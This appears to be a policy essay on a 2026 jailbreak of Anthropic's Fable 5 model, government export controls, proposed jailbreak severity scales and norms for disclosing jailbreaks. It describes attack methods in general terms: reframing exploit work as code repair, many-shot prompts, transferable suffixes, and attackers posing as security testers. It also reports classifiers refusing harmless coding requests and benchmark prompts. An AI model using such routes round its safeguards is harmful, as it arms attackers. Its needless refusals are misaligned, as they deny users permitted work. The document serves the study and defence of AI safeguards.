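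The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. CNAS also writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

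On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

A separate jailbreak claim from the same week is easy to confuse with Amazon's. According to Arms Cyber, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on 10 June that his team had got past Fable 5's classifiers. This is apparently the hacker's claim which Anthropic dismissed soon after the launch. Anthropic and Kahn trace the directive to Amazon's report. CNAS also mentions researchers at "several other companies", but Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

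### The government's concern and Amazon's finding

Anthropic says that the directive cited national security without giving details, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence when the company published its statement that day. According to Axios, Amazon had told officials that its researchers could reach parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. The concern is understandable because Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the safeguards failed, anyone with a subscription might get those abilities.

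The public descriptions of Amazon's work come mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

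Repairs can help an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn points out that someone could use the same process to find flaws in other people's software. A script that tests a repair may also attempt the attack, which would make it a rough exploit for any unrepaired copy of the program.

Anthropic first replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. By 30 June it had more detailed results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the flaws described in the report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

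These results come from Anthropic's own tests. An open letter from about 100 security professionals partly supports them, since it names several models that can review code in a similar way. But Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper when they signed. The letter also says that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which fits poorly with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5.

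Even if Anthropic's results are right, they don't show what the technique could do with harder code. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so weaker models had a fair chance of finding them. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It would be more worrying if the same technique could get Fable 5 to reveal a serious flaw that no other model can find. Testers could check this by using it on code whose flaws the other models miss, but Anthropic reports no such test.

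Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agrees that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would carry weight because it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But the statement is Anthropic's paraphrase and gives no success rates.

Several of those involved had commercial or political interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate the problem. Kahn writes, however, that it is still unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, cited the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting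 Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". These interests may help explain how fast events moved, but they are not evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a transparent legal process. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to some. That is a strong argument against a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, but it doesn't show that officials were wrong to worry about this jailbreak before anyone had tested it properly.

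### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris denies that the paper showed a bypass. She argues that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

Whether she is right depends on what Anthropic meant the model to refuse. Anthropic published a detailed list in July, after Fable 5 had returned. It sorts requests into four groups, two of which are "dual use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders.

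| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
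| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Amazon's results seem to span three of these groups. Repairing known flaws is benign, so Moussouris is right on this point. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, and getting past a block there intrudes only on the safety margin. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic says the technique involved only routine defensive work, but it classifies exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that weaker models could write. For the finding as a whole, Anthropic's term "minor jailbreak" seems fairer than "no jailbreak".

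### The new classifier and its price

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. These claims cover one known technique, not an adaptive attack.

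When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find every flaw that the report says Fable 5 found, so the new block does little to hinder an attacker looking for flaws of that kind. The block is useful mainly if the technique would also have worked for flaws that are harder to find.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Even a small error rate can block many harmless requests, because they far outnumber attacks. Suppose programmers send a million requests and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest will block about 5,000 harmless requests, which make up about 98 per cent of all the requests it blocks.

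The safety margin was already wide before the suspension. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because in each case the model refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the article reports that this happened with every prompt. A company choosing a model for its programmers would have learned little about Fable 5 from that test.

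Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. If Anthropic's figure is right, her prediction about a fix was too strong, but the extra refusals support her prediction about defence. In a later post for Luta Security, she argued that models that limit themselves are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, because attackers use open-weight and foreign models instead. That argument is weaker for any task at which Fable 5 is better than the alternatives.

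Developers can narrow a safety margin later. Anthropic has since rewritten the rules for Fable 5's separate biology classifier and retrained it to allow more harmless uses. The company has also said it will keep refining the new cybersecurity classifier to reduce false alarms.

### Two scales for severity

Security teams have long rated ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score of up to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks also need a standard measure of severity, because they will never be fully solved and organisations must decide which to deal with first. Without such a standard, Anthropic could call Amazon's finding minor while officials called it a threat to national security.

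Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after consulting Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
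- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain can score up to 4. The top score is for output that matches the level of a human expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if someone misused it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works, so the scale partly accounts for the jailbreak tax.

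The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables the safeguards for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

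The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The site calls the two scales "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the framework.

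| | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How soon he can use it | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts | 3: abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
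| Lowest score for breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one specific action or target |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | No improvement on existing tools, so ordinary policies and security ratings apply |

On both scales, a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities cannot get a high rating, even if it is easy to use and widely known. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still cause harm. One of its examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it produces a better attack than they could buy.

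Adding the scores makes more sense than it may appear to. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scale behaves like a logarithm, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability).

If the capability gain is zero, the product is zero, and the rule that scoring stops at zero capability gain has the same effect. The weakness of a sum is that it treats one point on any axis as equally serious. Nobody has shown that a small rise in discoverability increases expected harm as much as a one-point rise in capability gain.

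The Forum's scale, at least as Tom's Hardware describes it, has a different problem. A zero for capability gain depends on how the jailbroken model compares with other tools, but a three depends on how it compares with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a weak model seems to qualify for both scores. It is presumably meant to score zero, since the attacker could have used something else, but the final version of the scale should make this explicit.

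### How the same output loses severity

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. The company imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at two times.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| What other tools can do | None can find it (assumed) | Every scanner detects it |
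| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| Rating | More severe | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, but in 2021 it would have given an attacker a way into many systems whose owners did not know they were vulnerable. Today the attacker could get the same result from a free scanner. Some systems remain unrepaired, and an attack on one of them could do as much damage as before. The scale measures how much danger the jailbreak adds, and ordinary security ratings cover the rest.

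This explains why the dispute over Amazon's finding was hard to settle. By Anthropic's account, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models, so it would rate CJS-0 even though it was simple and soon became public. If it also revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, it would rate high, and its simplicity and publicity would add to the rating. The two sides could agree on everything Amazon's researchers had observed and still rate the technique very differently.

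Ratings also need dates because the baseline moves. A jailbreak that scores three for capability gain in 2026 could score zero in 2028, with no change in the model or its safeguards, because other tools have caught up. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it would be misleading as a record of progress, since the average severity rating for jailbreaks of a developer's models could fall every year while its safeguards stayed the same.

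### Who sets the baseline

The Frontier Model Forum's earlier *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called baselining an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. The question matters more under the new scales, because one judgement about the baseline can reduce a rating to zero.

It is unclear, for example, whether a rival's model should count as an existing tool if it helps only after being jailbroken too. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and attackers can jailbreak both into performing the same dangerous task. If jailbroken models count, each company can point to the other's model, so both jailbreaks score zero. Neither company then has to hurry to fix the problem, even though attackers would lose the capability altogether if both did.

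The zeros are correct in a limited sense, since a fix by one company alone would achieve little. But treating the two findings separately is a mistake, because the companies have to fix the problem together. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Under a moving baseline, one company's weak safeguards can also lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of other companies' models.

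0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale that treats such cases in the opposite way. Its severity score rises with the number of models and companies a technique affects, so a technique that works on ten models is rated far more serious than one that works on a single model. The scale would flag the shared problem immediately, but it could also give a high score to a technique that gets ten weak models to repeat textbook material. It would help to use both kinds of score, with a developer rating a jailbreak once against everything now available and again against what would remain if every company fixed the same weakness.

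### When small gains add up

Both scales rate one jailbreak at a time, but an attacker can use several. Suppose an attack has five steps, and existing tools give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of completing each one. His chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. A narrow jailbreak that raises his chance on one step to 80 per cent increases his overall chance to only about 10 per cent. Five such jailbreaks, one for each step, increase it to 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

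These numbers are invented, but attackers do divide up their work, as the GTG-1002 group did. A reviewer who examined each of that group's tasks separately might have found little capability gain in any of them.

Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a rating when a jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially greater risk. But reviewers can do so only if they know about the other findings, which may concern a different company's model. It is also unclear whether they can raise a score of zero, since scoring stops there under the draft. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping findings that scored zero on file and reviewing them together whenever a new one arrives.

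### Whether developers should grade themselves

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic tested whether other models could match Amazon's results, chose the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report, and then drafted a severity scale on which the incident, as Anthropic describes it, would rate zero. Its conclusion may still be right, and because it named the models it used, anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. But Moussouris said in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Since almost nobody can repeat the comparison, it is weak support for Anthropic's conclusion about its own product.

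Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem from the tester's side. They write that, in FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to choose a baseline that makes them look less severe, because a lower rating means less urgent work and less alarming news.

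Developers still have to be involved because they hold the logs, know what the model can do without safeguards, and can test a reported technique within hours. A government may also be a poor judge if it acts on verbal evidence or has a political quarrel with the company. Kumari reports that Microsoft would judge severity by consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. That standard works for an attack that has already happened, but it would have been little use to officials in June, who had to assess a jailbreak before they knew whether anyone would misuse it.

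A better arrangement would have an independent body, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, set the baseline by regularly publishing a list of cyber tasks that widely available tools can complete. The developer and an outside tester with access to the same evidence would then separately rate each jailbreak against the latest list. Anthropic has already promised to give US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. If the two ratings differed, officials could see whether the developer and the tester disagreed about what the model had done or about what attackers could do without it.

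## Whether and how to publish jailbreaks

In June 2026 Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and hardly anyone else could judge who was right, because few had read Amazon's report. If Amazon had published it, other researchers could have tried the technique on harder code, but attackers could also have used it until Anthropic had a fix. Anyone who discovers a jailbreak faces a similar choice, although there are options between publishing everything and telling nobody.

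### What publication gains and risks

The main argument for publishing jailbreaks is that it leads developers to fix flaws. A developer can't train a classifier on a technique it doesn't know about, and other developers may have the same weakness. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its red-teaming of GPT-5, and a benchmark it disclosed, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI is describing its own achievements here, and its account is better evidence for telling developers than for telling the public. Going public matters more when a developer has ignored a private report, because customers and journalists may then ask about the flaw.

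Publication also lets other people check results. Young could test TEMPEST on newer models because its inventors had described it, and Nguyen and colleagues reran other researchers' attacks and showed how much success rates depend on the judge. The public, too, has an interest in knowing that safeguards fail. A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI needs that information but does not need a working prompt.

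The obvious argument against publishing a jailbreak is that attackers can use it. Some models will never be fixed, because the developer doesn't respond or because people have already downloaded the parameters. Techniques also transfer between models, as Zou and colleagues' suffixes did, so a paper about one company's model can help attackers jailbreak the model of another company that nobody warned.

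### When disclosure favours the defender

AI researchers were arguing about publication before jailbreaks became a concern. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics replied, also borrowing from that field, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

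Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying the disclosure norms of software security to AI research. They argue that software flaws usually meet the conditions under which publication helps defenders more than attackers, and that AI research often does not. The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to get to everyone who needs it.

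The table applies the most relevant conditions to jailbreaks. The software column follows Shevlane and Dafoe.

| Condition | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Probably, if it is simple; much less often if it is a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model | Often, and they can remove the safeguards by retraining instead |
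| Is there a good fix? | Usually, often within weeks | Often for the known technique, but not for the underlying weakness | Only in a later version |
| Does the fix reach every copy? | Mostly, through updates | Yes, at once | No |

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range of capability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what the researcher releases. Releasing a finished prompt extends the zone to complete novices, because almost anyone can paste it into a chat window. A description of the general idea mostly helps people who already know how to write jailbreaks.

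The value of keeping a jailbreak secret depends on how widely it is known and how hard it is to find. A role-play trick that thousands of users have already tried isn't worth keeping secret. Secrecy is worthwhile for a universal jailbreak that took a specialist 100 hours to find, because few attackers would spend that long looking for it but many could use it once it was published.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They were thinking mainly of harms like faked voices, which exploit people's trust in a voice they recognise, a weakness nobody can patch. Jailbreaks of a model on the developer's servers are easier to fix because one company controls every copy. But their worry still applies to what happens after a jailbreak succeeds. If the model has helped someone make a pathogen, repairing the model does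 not undo that help, however quickly the developer does it.

### Whether jailbreaks can be repaired like software flaws

A programmer can remove an ordinary software flaw by changing the faulty lines of code, but nobody can identify lines in a language model that make it vulnerable to a jailbreak. The developer can only retrain the model or add a filter, which makes the attack less likely to work and may make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

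Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) shows that some defences against a jailbreak work much better than others. The attack fills a very long prompt with examples of the model complying with harmful requests. Anthropic first trained the model to refuse such prompts, but this only increased the prompt length needed for the attack to work. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked much better, in one case cutting the attack success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. Limiting prompt length would have eliminated the attack, but it would also have removed a feature that Anthropic's customers wanted.

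Google considers this kind of repair too slow for an ordinary disclosure programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

*Rapid Response* (2024) supports that reply. Its method retrains a safety classifier on a few observed jailbreaks and many variations generated from them. This substantially reduced the success rate of both the original kinds of attack and new variants, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The generated variations helped the classifier recognise attacks it hadn't seen.

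Google and its critics seem to be talking about different kinds of fix. A developer can often block a known technique quickly, as Anthropic did with Amazon's, but nobody has shown how to remove the general weakness that makes new techniques possible. Zou and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, where they expected their published examples to stop working but thought it unclear whether anyone could solve the underlying problem. The UK AI Security Institute's experience with GPT-5.6 fits this view, since it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing even as OpenAI fixed the previous ones.

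Even if Google is right about the general weakness, that doesn't mean it can do without a proper reporting channel. Rapid repair and long-term research both need examples, and someone has to supply them. Conventional disclosure programmes tend to promise a fix by a set date, and Google's argument works better as a reason not to make that promise.

Even with rapid repair, a classifier that recognises variations of an old attack may still fail against an adaptive one. The speed of repair also depends on detection, and an attacker who uses a technique quietly gives the developer no examples to learn from.

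Neither argument covers downloaded weights, because people running their own copy can ignore a new version of the model or leave out a new filter. A company that hosts an open-weight model could add a classifier to its own service, but this wouldn't affect private copies. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model may still add less harm than it seems to, because a competent attacker could already have removed the safeguards. It helps those who can copy a prompt but can't retrain a model.

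### What researchers have disclosed, and to whom

Four publications show how researchers have handled these risks in practice.

| Publication | Who heard first | What the researchers published | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (2023) | The companies hosting the closed models they tested | The method and results | Complete prompts |
| Anthropic (2024) | Other AI developers and academic researchers, in confidence | The technique, results and attempted fixes | No technical details, by its own account |
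| Hagendorff and colleagues (2026) | Nobody mentioned | The design, results and a possible defence | The attackers' instructions, the harmful requests and the conversations |
| FAR.AI (2026) | Frontier developers | Success rates, costs and general types of technique | Operational details of the attacks that worked |

It is hard to tell how long the companies had to respond. Zou and colleagues' ethics statement and Anthropic's announcement both mention advance notice but not its length. FAR.AI gave developers the unredacted *AI Security Leaderboard* report before releasing it on 29 July 2026. The results date from the week of 13 July, so developers can hardly have had the final figures for more than about two weeks. In computer security, one researcher told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay is often about a month, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave put it at a few months. The developers FAR.AI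 notified needed less time than that because the public version contained no ready-made attack.

Zou and colleagues defended publishing their method by arguing that it was simple, that similar techniques had appeared before, and that any dedicated team could have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports only part of this defence. If attackers would have found the method themselves, publication gives them little. But Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard whether similar work already exists or another group will soon publish. If everyone reasoned that way, each paper would add a little and nobody would be responsible for the total. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make.

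When Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, it gave a similar reason, that others would probably discover the attack soon. It also wanted more researchers to work on a fix and hoped to encourage developers to share such findings openly. Unlike outside researchers, it could protect at least one of the affected products before publishing, and it had already put some defences in place on its own models.

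Hagendorff and colleagues withheld more, and with good reason. Their attacking models apparently failed when told only to jailbreak the target, so a novice would have needed the detailed instructions. In the journal article, they offer these instructions to researchers on reasonable request. The article's ethics statement describes the work as an early warning to developers but doesn't mention telling any of them before publication. Withholding material from a final version achieves little if it has already circulated in an earlier draft, so researchers need to decide what to hold back before they first post their work.

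FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, who must state their organisation and intended use. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. This keeps them from attackers and should make it harder for a developer to pass the next test by training on the last one.

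The two recent publications withheld more than the two earlier ones. Four cases are too few to show that the field has become more cautious, but greater caution would be a reasonable response to the models' growing abilities.

### Whether attackers reuse published attacks

Testers reuse published attacks. FAR.AI adapted most of its techniques from public sources, and the UK AI Security Institute broke one older model with an attack that was already public. These results show what a criminal could do with public material. FAR.AI estimates that someone with a search engine could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes.

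The same evidence suggests that published prompts go out of date. FAR.AI's team rewrote most of the techniques because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, but expected the underlying mechanisms to still work in a new form. If the team is right, a withheld prompt would soon have stopped working anyway, and explaining its mechanism gives readers the information that stays useful. Withholding the prompt still protects against novices, who need the finished prompt, but much less against people who can rewrite the techniques as FAR.AI's team did.

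There is much less evidence about actual attackers. Boko Haram's units learned jailbreaking from visiting trainers, and the GTG-1002 group pretended to be doing defensive security tests, a tactic it probably didn't need a research paper to devise. It is unclear whether published research contributed to either case, since nobody knows where the trainers learned their methods. A technique may also pass from a paper to a forum and then to a criminal who has never heard of the paper.

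Developers could look for reuse of a published technique by searching their logs for it in the months before and after publication. They could also check how many of the accounts using it were asking for something dangerous. A sharp rise after publication would be evidence of reuse, while steady use beforehand would show that attackers already knew the technique. Even partial figures would be better than the present guesswork, though they would leave out copies of models running on private computers.

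### The reporting system in August 2026

Someone who wants to warn a developer privately may find no way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have each found universal jailbreaks or led teams that did, described the available channels in August 2026.

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty programme, for accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications |
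| Anthropic: the same weapons | A bounty programme, for accepted applicants | No disclosure outside the programme without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity, Fable 5 only | A channel open to anyone | Unpaid, but no non-disclosure agreement; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected companies |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks; no guarantee of action |
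| SpaceXAI | An email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | None described | Excludes jailbreaks from vulnerability reporting |

Google's feedback button lets users label an answer as unsafe, but there is nowhere to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests. SpaceXAI takes reports by email, which allows for an explanation. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company to report a universal jailbreak and enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Someone may have read his report, but he had no idea whether anyone was fixing the problem.

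A non-disclosure agreement can stop someone who finds a jailbreak from warning other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak through one of the weapons bounties may tell a second company that its model has the same flaw. These terms may make it hardest to report jailbreaks that work on every model, which are the ones that most need to be reported privately to many developers.

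The developers also decide how serious each report is, often by criteria that the researcher can't see. Anthropic has published the criteria in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity, under which a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public. This correctly reflects what attackers can get hold of, but it also means that a company can lower a rating by keeping the finder quiet.

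Researchers may hesitate to test a model at all, because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and a company's promise not to pursue people who report security flaws may not apply when its programme excludes jailbreaks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection as one of the main obstacles to outside testing, along with a shortage of reporting channels and the lack of a habit of using them. It recommends that developers offer a safe harbour, a commitment to protect people who test in good faith.

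A safe harbour needs conditions, because attackers can claim to be testers, as GTG-1002 did. Developers could require testers to register beforehand, or to report what they find within a few days and not keep the dangerous answers. The reporting rule would be awkward for attackers but not for honest researchers, who would want to comply anyway.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to let people publish a working jailbreak immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a powerful one is too dangerous to post on social media before the developer has fixed it. For weapons, a screenshot proving that the model gave detailed instructions is itself dangerous because it contains those instructions.

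Confidentiality may remain useful after the developer has blocked one version of an attack, because the mechanism may still work in another form or on a competitor's model. Knowledge about defences can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system whose design shows people how to avoid detection. A bounty participant who has spent weeks learning what a classifier blocks has this kind of knowledge.

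Disclosing that a safeguard failed gives an attacker very little information, so none of this justifies keeping the failure secret permanently. A company has a commercial reason to want that secrecy, because it can advertise that its model survived outside testing only if the people who broke it keep quiet.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also leads companies to ignore reports, since a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Their evidence is indirect. They cite legal scholars who warned of this incentive in 2024, and OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by AI, though OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report might even be riskier than answering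 it, because the researcher keeps a copy and can show a court that the company received it.

The current terms may drive away the people developers most need. Anthropic has written that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings on X rather than sign an agreement. They also report that users of Hacker News, a technology forum, mostly criticised the terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One commenter said the subject was exactly in their area of interest but the agreement was a lot to ask, though forum comments are weak evidence about what skilled researchers do.

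### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their criteria for severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. They would keep reporting channels open all year for both weapons and cyberattacks. They would also routinely share data on jailbreaks and defences, for which members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement.

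A longer-term proposal is for an independent organisation to receive all jailbreak reports. It would check who was submitting, grade each finding by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the companies. The organisation would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

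One proposed model for disclosing jailbreaks is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, which has handled software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC accepts a report, helps the affected companies coordinate their fixes, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. The main advantage of this process, called coordinated disclosure, is that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

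In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It could solve the problem of where to send a report, but it can't make a developer respond, and routing reports doesn't by itself provide payment, legal protection or a common standard of severity.

A clearing house would have problems that CERT/CC mostly avoids. Judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is accurate takes a specialist, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recognise, and few are available. The organisation would also hold universal jailbreaks for every major model, some not yet fixed, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It could reduce that risk by deleting prompts after the developers had confirmed a fix, but it would then be harder to check whether the same flaw had returned.

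The proposal is more careful than the kind of borrowing from computer security that Shevlane and Dafoe warned about, because full prompts would stay confidential after a fix. It does borrow the practice of telling every affected company first and setting a time limit, which makes sense even if the repairs are imperfect. Gleave's organisation tests safeguards professionally and might benefit if outside testers had a larger role, but the restrictive terms that he and Barton-Cooper quote from the bounty programmes are still a real obstacle.

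### Comparing the options

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 100 attackers want to jailbreak a model and two already know a technique that works. Full publication would let 50 of the 100 use it, and publishing the results without the prompts would let ten reconstruct it. The developer needs 30 days to fix the model after a private report. After full publication it hurries and needs only ten days. If only the results are published, it needs 30 because it has to reconstruct the attack. The table counts attacker-days, the number of attackers with a working jailbreak multiplied by the days they have it.

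| Choice | Calculation | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody, and the flaw lasts a year | 2 × 365 | 730 |
| Publish everything at once | 50 × 10 | 500 |
| Publish results without prompts, with no private report | 10 × 30 | 300 |
| Report privately and publish after the repair | 2 × 30 | 60 |
| Report privately, get no response and publish everything after 90 days | 2 × 90 + 50 × 10 | 680 |

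Publishing after repair is by far the best choice here. But it depends on the developer making the repair. If the developer does nothing, a 90-day deadline followed by publication is only slightly better than silence. Full publication is better than silence only if the repair takes less than about 15 days. For a downloaded model that nobody can repair, 50 attackers would have a working technique indefinitely, or 18,250 attacker-days in the first year.

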